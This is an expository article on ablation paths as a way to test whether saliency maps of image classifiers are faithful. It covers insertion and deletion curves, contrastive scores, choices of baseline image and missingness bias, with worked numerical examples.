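# Ablation Paths: Testing Whether Saliency Maps of Image Classifiers Are Faithful

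## Saliency maps and the question of faithfulness

An ablation path is a sequence of masks that gradually turns an image into a neutral one, such as a blurred copy of itself. The experimenter runs an image classifier on the partly erased image at each step and records the output. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the study of why trained models produce particular results. It can both check and produce saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the parts of an image on which a classification supposedly rests. Saliency maps are easy to compute but hard to verify, because nobody has an independent record of which pixels a large neural network used.

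### What a classifier outputs and what a map adds

An image classifier is a function that takes the colour values of all the pixels in an image and returns one number for each of its classes ("lighthouse", "dog", "malignant"). In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) interpret this number as the amount of evidence for or against the class. Many networks convert these numbers into probabilities between 0 and 1 as a last step, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. The number for the class being examined is called the class score.

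A saliency map assigns each pixel a value for its importance to one class score, to show where in the image the evidence for that class lay. The score alone doesn't show this. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, also detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

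Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), is one of three methods that come up often in this literature. It takes the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that record where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each map by its average gradient, which measures how strongly the class score responds to small changes in the map, then sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a map of regions, only 14 × 14 cells for the older network VGG, which software then stretches over the image.

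*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method follows a straight line from a neutral image, typically a black one, to the image being classified. It averages each pixel's gradient along the line and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. The resulting values add up to the difference between the two images' class scores.

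RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, makes many copies of the image, hides random parts of each, and records the class score of each copy. A pixel's importance is the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible, so the method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

### Why maps of the same image disagree

These procedures often produce quite different maps for the same image and classifier. Samek and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion, an older method that slides a patch over the image and measures how much the score drops at each position. Occlusion highlighted rough regions, while integrated gradients produced a fine speckle of pixels for and against the class. For VGG-16, the compressed heat maps averaged about 5,800 bytes with integrated gradients and about 700 with occlusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, found the same contrast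 on an infected blood smear. Grad-CAM highlighted coarse regions, which were concentrated near the parasite for two of the networks. Integrated gradients produced pixel-level detail, and its overlap with another fine-grained method resembled salt-and-pepper noise.

Resolution explains part of the disagreement, but the deeper reason is that the methods compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, concludes that it would be strange for the two maps to agree in the most commonly reported conflicts. In a simple example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model takes two inputs, a and b, and returns the smaller one. Both inputs start at 0, then a rises to 1 and b to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. How much of that rise is due to a?

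On the straight line between start and end, a is always the smaller input, so the output follows a alone and integrated gradients credits a with the whole rise. Another rule, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from start to end one at a time and averages over both orders. The first switch changes nothing, since the other input is still 0, and the second produces the whole rise, so on average each input gets one half. Both rules are defensible, and under each the credits add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them seems somewhat subjective.

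A method's settings can also change its map. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier work in which changing the size of the grey occlusion square shifted the focus of the heat map. So a conflict between two maps does not by itself show that either is unfaithful. The user still has to choose between them, apparently with little guidance. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants reported such conflicts in their day-to-day work, and the study found no principled procedure for resolving them.

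### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Choosing the saliency map that looks right selects for plausibility, not faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to images.

Suppose a classifier labels a breast scan malignant and a saliency map highlights the lesion. A radiologist would find the map convincing. But if someone paints over the lesion with ordinary tissue and the malignancy score barely changes, the score depended mostly on something else in the scan, and the map is plausible but unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) warns of this possibility in breast MRI. Such a map is more dangerous than one that looks like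 noise, because it gives the radiologist a reason to trust the score.

A second measurement would solve the problem in this example, and Jaheen (2026) made one on mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* Besides checking whether the peak of each map fell on the lesion, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and recorded how much the malignancy score dropped. Jaheen then subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A difference above zero means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. The three networks relied on the lesion less in dense breasts than in others. The position of a heat map could not have established this difference in the classifiers.

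In one experiment on brain scans, training improved localization without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of saliency inside the tumour outline rose from 11% to 18%, and the peak of the map fell on the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The small changes in those measures are weak evidence, because the experiment used one dataset, one network and one random seed. Still, anyone who had looked only at the overlap with the tumour would have reported a better explanation. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown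 that a model can predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour.

Conversely, a faithful map may look wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map marks the road, but this counts as an error when the map is compared with a box that a person drew around the car. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make the same point with a handwritten 3. It differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left, so the evidence includes blank parts of the image. A good outline of the object is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

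### Removing what the map marks

A test of faithfulness has to use the classifier itself. Every removal test is based on the idea that if the marked pixels matter, removing them should change the classifier's output more than removing pixels that the map leaves dark.

Its early form worked on black-and-white digits, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the opposite value. In one experiment, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* took images of a 3 and flipped the pixels that its map had marked as evidence against an 8. Partway through, the classifier identified the digit as an 8.

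Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs in 2015. They ranked blocks of 9 × 9 pixels by saliency, overwrote them with random values starting from the most relevant, and measured how far the class score had fallen after each block. A larger average fall over all steps means a better ranking. After 100 blocks they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They ran this on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, with random orderings for comparison. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, scored best on all three. On one collection, maps made from the plain gradient did worse than the random order. The networks are long outdated, but the procedure is still used, under the name pixel flipping.

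All such tests involve the same few objects. The target image, x0, is the one whose classification needs an explanation. The baseline image, x1, supplies the replacement pixels; it should be neutral, at least in containing nothing that would lead the classifier to the target's class. A mask holds a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the target image and 1 puts the baseline image in its place. For a mask m, the classifier receives the blend

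(1 − m) · x0 + m · x1,

calculated pixel by pixel. (RISE uses the opposite convention, in which 1 keeps the pixel.)

Most researchers now know the test in the form that Petsiuk and colleagues gave it. Their deletion curve plots the class score as pixels are removed from the target image, from most to least salient. Their insertion curve plots the score as pixels are restored in the same order to a canvas without the image's content. The area under each curve summarises the result, and should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

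Suppose an image consists of four equal quarters and only one carries the class, so the score is 1 when that quarter is present and 0 when it is missing. A map that ranks the decisive quarter first produces the deletion scores 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. With straight lines between the points, the area under this curve is 0.125. A map that ranks the quarter last produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and an area of 0.875. For insertion, the two areas are swapped. Real images are usually more complicated, since several regions may each be enough for the class, or may be enough only together.

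The areas also depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour and started insertion from a blurred image. Sundararajan and colleagues had already cautioned that a score may drop merely because the network was not trained on such damaged images.

Another weakness of the area is that it discards the intermediate images. When Samek and colleagues applied pixel flipping to integrated gradients for their review, the score at first fell faster than with any other method they tried. In one example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the class score had mostly gone after 10% of the pixels were removed, yet a person could still plainly see the dog. That early drop would count in the map's favour, but the image suggests that the removal disrupted the network without taking away what makes the image a dog. Someone would have to look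 at the image to notice this.

### The origin of ablation paths

In *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), Justus Sagemüller and Olivier Verdier of the Western Norway University of Applied Sciences studied the series of intermediate images between a target image and a baseline image. They started from the disagreement between existing methods and observed that several of them amount to different routes from the target to the baseline. Integrated gradients fades every pixel at the same rate, while pixel flipping switches pixels over one at a time in the order of the map. An ablation path is any such route along which removed pixels never come back and the removed area grows at a steady pace. Sagemüller and Verdier posted the paper in September 2022, revised it in April 2023, and published the peer-reviewed version in 2023 in the series Communications in Computer and Information Science.

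An ablation path has two uses. It can score any existing saliency map. The map's ranking sets the order of removal, and the class scores along the way show how well that order captures what the classifier depends on. It can also produce a new map, by searching for a path that preserves the class as long as possible, or destroys it as early as possible, and condensing that path into a single heat map. Sagemüller and Verdier said their main purpose was to unify existing methods mathematically, but their experiments mostly concern the search for new maps.

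## Turning a saliency map into an ablation path and scoring it

A saliency map is a single picture, so scoring it with an ablation path first requires turning it into a series of masks.

### What counts as an ablation path

Let m(t) be the mask at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1 and measures progress along the path. Blending the target image x0 with the baseline image x1 through this mask gives a frame, x(t), which is an image that the classifier can process and a person can look at. Sagemüller and Verdier impose three conditions on the masks:

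- Boundary conditions: at every pixel, m(0) = 0 and m(1) = 1.
- Monotonicity: if s ≤ t, then m(s) ≤ m(t) at every pixel.
- Constant speed: the average of m(t) over the whole image equals t.

The boundary conditions rule out tests that start from a damaged image or stop early. Samek and colleagues stopped their 2015 test after changing about a sixth of each photograph, so the order of the remaining pixels did not affect the result. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) preferred the insertion and deletion curves because these run until every pixel has changed.

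Monotonicity means that a removed pixel never comes back. Without it, an experimenter could choose the best mask separately for each amount of removal. The frame at 50% might then show a dog's head and the frame at 60% only its legs, and nobody could trace the change in score to particular pixels. But the best half of an image to keep need not contain the best quarter, and in that case no monotone path includes both. To show that the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of pixels of every size, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, have to assume that the best sets are nested.

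Constant speed means that at time 0.3 the path has removed 30% of the image. Without this condition, a path could leave the photograph intact for nine tenths of the time and erase everything in the last tenth. If the classifier gives the intact photograph a score of 0.95, such a path would average at least 0.855 whatever the order of removal. Sagemüller and Verdier regard constant speed as more a convention than a necessity, since one can re-time any path that meets the other two conditions. But the scores of two maps are comparable only if both paths have removed the same share of the image at each moment.

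Progress along a path can be measured by the change in the classifier's prediction instead of by removed area. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) plan a path in evenly spaced steps between the classifier's original prediction and one that gives every class the same probability. This suits their purpose, a new version of integrated gradients, but it would be a poor way to score a saliency map because the plan largely fixes the class score at each step in advance.

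### From a ranking to a path

Sagemüller and Verdier turn a saliency map into a path by raising a threshold over time and removing every pixel whose saliency is below it. The threshold at time t is log(t / (1 − t)), which rises from minus infinity to plus infinity and so passes every possible saliency value. It is about −2.2 at t = 0.1, 0 at t = 0.5 and 2.2 at t = 0.9. This removes pixels in order from least to most salient, the reverse of the order used for a deletion curve.

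The thresholded path meets the first two conditions but usually not the third. If all the values of a map lie between 0 and 1, the path removes nothing until t = 0.5 and has removed the whole image shortly after t = 0.73. Relabelling each mask by the area it removes fixes this. For example, the mask that removes 30% of the image moves to t = 0.3.

This relabelling keeps only the order of the pixels, so doubling every saliency value, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, leaves the path unchanged. A map that gives almost all the importance to one pixel and a map that spreads it nearly evenly receive the same score if they rank the pixels identically. A thresholded path therefore can't test whether the sizes of the saliency values mean anything. Hama and colleagues cite critics who made the same complaint about insertion and deletion tests.

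Ties need separate treatment. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so a large part of its map can have exactly the same saliency. Suppose this part covers 60% of the image. The threshold then removes it in one jump, and no mask exists for time 0.3. In the appendix to their paper, Sagemüller and Verdier fill the gap with a linear fade. All the tied pixels move towards the baseline image together, so at time 0.3 each of them has a mask value of 0.5. (Their main text describes the path as staying constant for longer instead, but a pause would stop the removed area from growing and so break the third condition.)

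The usual alternative is to order tied pixels by a fixed rule, as Møller and colleagues do when they define a ranking. If that rule ran from the top left to the bottom right, the score would partly depend on where the unimportant pixels lay in the photograph. The fade avoids this bias, but it produces half-transparent frames that look unlike any photograph.

If a map gives every pixel the same value, it doesn't rank them, so its path fades all pixels at the same rate. This is the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses.

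### The retaining, dissipating and contrastive scores

Let F be the class score, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The retaining score of a path is the average of F over all its frames:

retaining score of m = ∫ F(x(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The retaining score is high if the classifier still detects the class after most of the image has been removed. If the classifier's output were 1 until some time t* and 0 afterwards, the score would equal t*, the share of the image removed by the time the class disappeared. Real outputs usually fall more gradually, but a retaining score of 0.75 still means, roughly, that the classifier detects the class until the least important three quarters of the image are gone.

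The dissipating score is one minus the same average, so it is high if the class disappears early. For a single path it adds nothing to the retaining score, since the two always sum to 1. It becomes informative when applied to the complement of the path, 1 − m, which removes exactly what m keeps. Sagemüller and Verdier combine the two in the contrastive score:

contrastive score of m = retaining score of m + dissipating score of (1 − m)

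This score ranges from 0 to 2. A map scores high only if its most salient pixels are enough for the classifier to predict the class and removing them stops it from doing so.

In practice, the average is estimated from a limited number of frames. If the class score falls steadily, 20 equal steps with straight lines between them give the average to within 0.025. This guarantee doesn't hold if the score jumps up and down. Møller and colleagues prove a bound that holds for a curve of any shape when the points are chosen at random. By that bound, about 185 points are enough to come within 0.1 of the true average with 95% probability.

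### The link with insertion and deletion areas

Sagemüller and Verdier note that thresholded paths generalise the usual pixel-removal tests. The following derivation uses only their definitions but is not from their paper. It assumes that the insertion and deletion curves use the same baseline image and treat ties and the steps between pixels in the same way as the path does.

At time t, the thresholded path has removed the least salient share t of the image, so the frame still contains the most salient share 1 − t. The insertion curve reaches this same image when it has restored the share 1 − t. The path therefore runs through the insertion curve backwards, and because an average doesn't depend on direction,

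retaining score of m = insertion area.

The complement swaps the kept pixels and the removed ones. At time t its frame contains the least salient share t and lacks the most salient share 1 − t, which makes it an image from the deletion curve. The average over these frames is the deletion area, so

dissipating score of (1 − m) = 1 − deletion area.

Adding the two lines gives

contrastive score = 1 + insertion area − deletion area.

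The same reasoning gives the score expected by chance. Reversing a ranking makes the most salient pixel the least salient. The new insertion curve is the old deletion curve run backwards, and the new deletion curve is the old insertion curve run backwards. This swaps the areas under the two curves, so the contrastive scores of a ranking and its reverse always add up to 2. In a uniformly random ranking, every order is as likely as its reverse, so the expected score is exactly 1 for any classifier and any image. A map with no ranking, whose path is the plain fade, also scores exactly 1.

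Hama and colleagues reached an equivalent result differently. They split the model's output into the effects of single inputs and of their combinations, and proved that the expected gap between the two curves is zero under a random order. The chance level of a single curve varies with how the inputs combine, so a retaining score of 0.6 may be excellent for one photograph and worse than chance for another.

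*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) calls the difference between the two areas the symmetric relevance gain. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of models that read documents, calls it the "area between the perturbation curves". Adding 1 to this difference gives a contrastive score. In the main comparison by Blücher and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation had a gain of 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.23 (contrastive scores of 1.35 and 1.23). A method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient had a gain of only 0.05, which rose to 0.19 when they ignored the signs of its saliency values. Anyone scoring a map with negative values therefore has to decide beforehand whether evidence against the class should rank at the bottom or near the top.

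Readers converting published areas should also check the order in which pixels are removed. Møller and colleagues formally define the deletion curve by removing the least relevant pixels first. With a single baseline image, their two areas always add up to 1, so the second adds no information.

A more common obstacle is that the two curves use different baseline images, a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues did this, and Møller and colleagues still do. The identity then fails, and 1 is no longer the chance level. Measurements from Hama and colleagues show how much this can matter. EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified their photograph of an albatross, and a smoothed form of integrated gradients ranked the bird's face highest, especially the eye and beak. With a black baseline image, the insertion area was 0.201 and the deletion area 0.270.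 This gives a contrastive score of 0.931, slightly below chance for a map that looks sensible. For the same map and classifier, combining the insertion area for a blurred baseline, 0.740, with the deletion area for the black one gives 1.470. One photograph doesn't show how common such reversals are, but it is reason enough to compute both areas with the same baseline image.

### A worked example with four regions

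A hypothetical photograph of a dog consists of four equal regions: the head (A), the body (B), grass (C) and sky (D). One saliency map ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and another ranks them C, A, B, D. The table gives the class score for each set of regions that remains visible, with the set in brackets.

| Ranking and curve | None visible | One | Two | Three | All visible | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
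| A, B, C, D: insertion | 0.02 | 0.70 (A) | 0.90 (AB) | 0.94 (ABC) | 0.95 | 0.756 |
| A, B, C, D: deletion | 0.02 | 0.04 (D) | 0.08 (CD) | 0.30 (BCD) | 0.95 | 0.226 |
| C, A, B, D: insertion | 0.02 | 0.05 (C) | 0.85 (AC) | 0.94 (ABC) | 0.95 | 0.581 |
| C, A, B, D: deletion | 0.02 | 0.04 (D) | 0.20 (BD) | 0.93 (ABD) | 0.95 | 0.414 |

Insertion runs through its row from left to right, and deletion from right to left. The areas come from the trapezoid rule, which draws straight lines between the points, so the two end values count half. For the first row this is

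(0.02/2 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.94 + 0.95/2) / 4 = 0.756.

The ablation path for the first map removes the sky, then the grass, the body and the head. Its class scores are 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.02 (the first row, read from right to left). Its retaining score is 0.756. The complement has a dissipating score of 1 − 0.226 = 0.774, so the contrastive score is 1.530. The reversed ranking D, C, B, A would score 0.470. The second map has a contrastive score of 1.168, calculated from the unrounded areas.

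Both curves have the same two end values, which cancel when one area is subtracted from the other. This leaves the score of the top-ranked regions minus the score of the same number of bottom-ranked ones, for one, two and three visible regions. For the first map, the head alone scores 0.66 higher than the sky alone, head and body score 0.82 higher than grass and sky, and the image without sky scores 0.64 higher than the image without the head. A quarter of the sum of these differences is 0.53, the amount by which the map exceeds chance.

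Ranking the grass first is a serious error in the second map, since the grass alone gives an output of only 0.05 and removing it lowers the classifier's output by only 0.02. The map's contrastive score is still above 1 because it ranks the head and the body above the sky. A score above 1 means that the order as a whole beats a random one, so the top-ranked region can still be irrelevant.

Researchers also run tests with only a few regions. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, ranks layers of tissue in medical images, inserts and deletes them one by one, and computes both areas and their difference by the trapezoid rule. The difference can still be interpreted, but it no longer fits a scale from 0 to 2 because the study records the classifier's raw output instead of a probability.

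### Why the best pixels to keep are often not the best to remove

The dog's head does well on both counts, since it scores 0.70 alone and the score falls to 0.30 without it. Sagemüller and Verdier expected this to be typical. When they searched for the best possible paths, they expected the features that a retaining path kept longest to be roughly those that a dissipating path removed first, but often they were not. In some photographs, there was so much evidence that almost any feature could preserve the class. In others, the classification was so brittle that removing almost anything changed it.

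Two more invented photographs show how the retaining and contrastive scores differ. The first has two dogs, each in its own quarter of the image, with grass and sky in the other two. The class score is 1 as long as at least one dog is visible, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one saliency map ranks the quarters left dog, right dog, grass, sky, and another ranks them left dog, grass, sky, right dog. Both rankings have an insertion area of 0.875, because the left dog alone secures the class, so the retaining score can't distinguish them. But the second ranking leaves the right dog in place until the end of the deletion test. Its deletion area is therefore 0.875, compared with 0.375 for the first, and its contrastive score is 1.0, compared with 1.5.

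The second photograph shows a bicycle, which the classifier recognises only if both wheels are visible. Removing either wheel brings the score to 0, so any ranking that starts with a wheel has a deletion area of 0.125, even if it puts the other wheel last. The insertion area, however, is 0.625 if the two wheels come first and 0.125 if the second wheel comes last. The contrastive scores are again 1.5 and 1.0.

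Hama and colleagues trace such conflicts to interactions between the inputs. If each region contributed a fixed amount to the score whatever else was visible, the same order would be best for both tests. The interaction of two regions is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the dogs and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the wheels. An interaction affects the insertion curve only once every region involved is visible. A good insertion order therefore adds both wheels early, but it can leave the second dog until last without lowering its score.

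The same conflict exists for explanations that only select a set of features. Two common criteria are sufficiency, which measures how little the score drops when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much it drops when only those features are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the choice between them must be justified by the purpose of the explanation. For example, someone who wants to know whether the visible lesion is enough for a diagnosis would use sufficiency, while someone who suspects that the diagnosis depends on a scanner label would use comprehensiveness.

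Blücher and colleagues explain why a whole benchmark may leave more room for improvement on one score than on the other. Let r be the average class score when pixels are removed in random order. A deletion area can't be smaller than 0 and a retaining score can't exceed 1, so a map can beat chance by at most r on deletion and 1 − r on retaining. In the photograph with two dogs r is 0.708, so even a random order retains the class well and most of the room for improvement is in deletion. For the bicycle r is 0.292, so most of the room is in retaining. The method of removing pixels also changes r, because some replacements disturb a classifier more than others.

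They tested the consequences on 100 photographs with 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of replacing pixels, four numbers of regions and two versions of the network ResNet50. In each set-up they ranked the same few saliency methods and a random order. Deletion alone produced 17 different rankings and removing the least salient pixels first produced 23, so a researcher could have picked a set-up to favour a preferred method. The contrastive score, which is the difference between the two areas, produced 7 rankings, and these differed only in the order of methods that were close together or near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the contrastive score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided measures. This consistency makes the contrastive score a better default than either one-sided measure, although the 40 set-ups could still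 share the same error because they all erase parts of a photograph.

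## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A classifier needs a colour value for every pixel, so an experimenter has to replace removed pixels with other values. On an ablation path, these come from the baseline image. The class score of a frame therefore depends on the replacement pixels as well as on the missing content. Switching from a black baseline to a blurred one changes every frame but the first, and it can reverse the ranking of two saliency maps.

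| Replacement | What the classifier receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, white, grey or the average colour of the dataset | Flat patches and hard edges that hardly occur in photographs |
| Average colour of each region | Every removed region painted in its own average | Outlines and colours survive |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the target image | Colours and layout survive |
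| Noise or shuffling | Random values, or the image's own pixels in random positions | Textures unlike any photograph |
| Another photograph | Pixels from a random training image | Evidence for another class |
| Inpainting | New content that fits the surrounding pixels | The new content may restore the evidence |
| Attention masking | Nothing, because the network skips the patch | Works only in transformers, and only for whole patches |

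Attention masking requires a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and the experimenter can exclude any token from this exchange.

### Two demands on a replacement

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, argue that a replacement should remove the information in the pixels while leaving an image that still resembles the classifier's training images. Otherwise the image is off-distribution, and its class score may reflect how unusual it is instead of the missing content.

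Painting each region in its own average colour can remove very little information. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%, divided it into segments and covered all but one of them. With average colours, the probability was still 77%, because the steps in colour between neighbouring segments preserved edges in the picture. With black, it was 9%. But an almost entirely black picture is a strange input, which could lower the probability even if evidence for the dog remained, so this result doesn't show that black is the better choice. Sokol and Flach also point out that using any fixed colour assumes that the classifier doesn't associate that colour with any particular class.

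Picard and colleagues measured both properties for 11 replacements. They measured removal by how far the network's raw outputs shrank as the replacement spread over the image, and strangeness by the distance from the image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. No replacement did well on both, and those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data.

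Even a featureless image can carry information for a network. When Picard and colleagues fed several baseline images to ResNet50V2 on their own, the network predicted a class with high confidence for many of them. Checking for this on an ablation path requires no extra computation, because the last frame is the baseline image itself. Sagemüller and Verdier assume a class score near 1 for the target image and near 0 for the baseline image, but the baseline's scores for other classes matter too. For example, a baseline image that the network confidently labels "crossword puzzle" meets the assumption for a photograph of a dog, but pieces of it may add evidence for crossword puzzles to every frame along the path.

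### Why the best ranking depends on the baseline image

The dependence already appears in the simplest possible model. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If a pixel has the value x and the weight w, replacing it with the value b lowers the output by

w · x − w · b = w(x − b).

Removing the pixels with the largest drops first gives the smallest deletion area. For example, two pixels with weights w = (2, 1) and values x = (0.6, 1.0) give the intact image an output of 2.2. The table compares a black baseline image (b = 0) with a mid-grey one (b = 0.5).

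| Baseline value | Drop for pixel 1 | Drop for pixel 2 | Deletion area, pixel 1 first | Deletion area, pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.925 | 1.775 |

With a black baseline, the best map ranks pixel 1 first. With a grey baseline, the best map ranks pixel 2 first, because pixel 1 is already close to mid-grey and replacing it changes little. The order flips at b = 0.2. Both rankings are correct, because turning the pixels black has a different effect from turning them grey. Replacing a pixel that already has the baseline colour changes nothing, whatever its weight, so a black baseline is a poor choice for explaining a photograph of a black cat.

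Some saliency methods therefore start with an advantage. In a linear model, the plain gradient ranks pixels by w, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value ranks them by w · x. Integrated gradients ranks them by w(x − b), where b is the pixel's value in the baseline image at which the method's straight-line path starts. If the test uses the same baseline image, integrated gradients is guaranteed to give the best possible order in this model.

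Picard and colleagues state two propositions of this kind. They give a proof that, when black replaces the removed pixels, the deletion area is smallest for the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, integrated gradients from black, occlusion and RISE. The proof reverses the weighting, but its conclusion is correct. They claim that, when uniform noise replaces the removed pixels, the deletion area is smallest for the plain gradient and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

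The claim about noise has a sign error. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel raises the output by 0.5w on average, because the noise averages 0.5. In the example above, disturbing pixel 1 adds 1.0 on average and disturbing pixel 2 adds 0.5. Disturbing the pixels with the largest weights first therefore makes the output climb fastest, which gives the largest deletion area, not the smallest. The proposition holds only with the sign reversed. It also doesn't describe the paper's experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. With replacement, the expected drop is w(x − 0.5), as in the grey row of the table, where ranking by weight alone would put the wrong pixel first. The paper's broader point still holds, because black and grey already give different best orders.

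### How far rankings move in practice

Nobody can calculate the best order this way on a deep network, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect. They computed deletion areas for more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The ranking of the methods changed greatly when they changed the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

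The insertion ranking on ResNet50 was much steadier, but they don't count this as an advantage. They estimate that about 80% of the insertion area came from off-distribution inputs, whereas about 80% of the deletion area came from images still close to the training data. Deletion starts from the intact photograph and accumulates most of its area before the image is badly damaged, while insertion starts from the bare baseline image. They think the methods that do well on insertion are those that make the image recognisable in the fewest steps, and that this favours the same methods whichever replacement is used. The percentages are less exact than they look, since an image moves away from the training data gradually and the boundary is a matter of choice. The finding still matters for ablation paths because the retaining score equals the insertion area. If two maps keep their order under several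 baseline images, the reason may be how the network behaves on strange inputs.

In deletion tests by Blücher and colleagues, integrated gradients came first of three methods when pixels from random training photographs replaced the deleted ones, but last when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled in the missing areas.

They also compared the effect of the replacement with that of the other choices in such a test, again using r, the average class score under random removal. The replacement affected r most, with an average interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. They read a high r as a sign of reliable images, since the network can still use what remains. But r can also be high because the replacement failed to remove anything. The dog that kept 77% of its probability under average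 colours, for example, would raise r.

The effect of a replacement also depends on how the network was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture. When they covered regions with the average colour of the dataset, the standard version soon stopped predicting the class, while the other predicted it confidently even in heavily covered images. The second version's training had included elaborately altered images, and it had apparently learned to ignore flat patches. An experimenter therefore can't tell just by looking at a replacement how it will affect a given network.

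Their proposed fix, the symmetric relevance gain (insertion area minus deletion area), gave fairly consistent rankings across their 40 set-ups. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 saliency methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and the ranking still changed depending on the replacement. They suspect that the earlier 40 set-ups included too few replacements that remove a lot of information.

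The linear model shows that subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area can't, in general, remove the dependence on the baseline image. For the map that ranks pixel 1 first, the difference is 1.15 − 1.05 = 0.10 with the black baseline and 1.775 − 1.925 = −0.15 with the grey one. Chance gives a difference of 0, so the map scores above chance with black and below it with grey. A claim that one map is more faithful than another should therefore be tested with at least two different kinds of baseline image. If the order of the maps changes between baselines, the experimenter should report that the comparison is undecided.

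### When the gap itself counts as evidence

The classifier may treat the gaps as an object, which is worse than the replacement leaving traces of the original. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. It stopped predicting a flatworm whether they removed the most salient, the least salient or random patches. Across many photographs with half the patches blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, a shift they call missingness bias. Even when they removed only a quarter of the image, most of the new predictions had little to do with its content.

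They then checked whether a removal test could still recognise a good explanation. The explanations came from LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off to estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. They compared ResNet-50's own explanations with those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Blacking out the top regions changed ResNet-50's prediction about equally often in all four cases. The test could not tell good explanations from random ones because the black squares affected the prediction more than the choice of regions did.

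For the vision transformer, patches were removed by dropping their tokens instead of painting over them. Its predictions stayed the same or changed to related classes, even when many patches were removed. The removal test also worked again. Removing the patches ranked highest by the transformer's own explanations changed its prediction fastest, followed by those from a second transformer's explanations. Removing the patches chosen by ResNet-50's explanations or by random ones had little effect. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images also made the test work, but it changes the network being examined.

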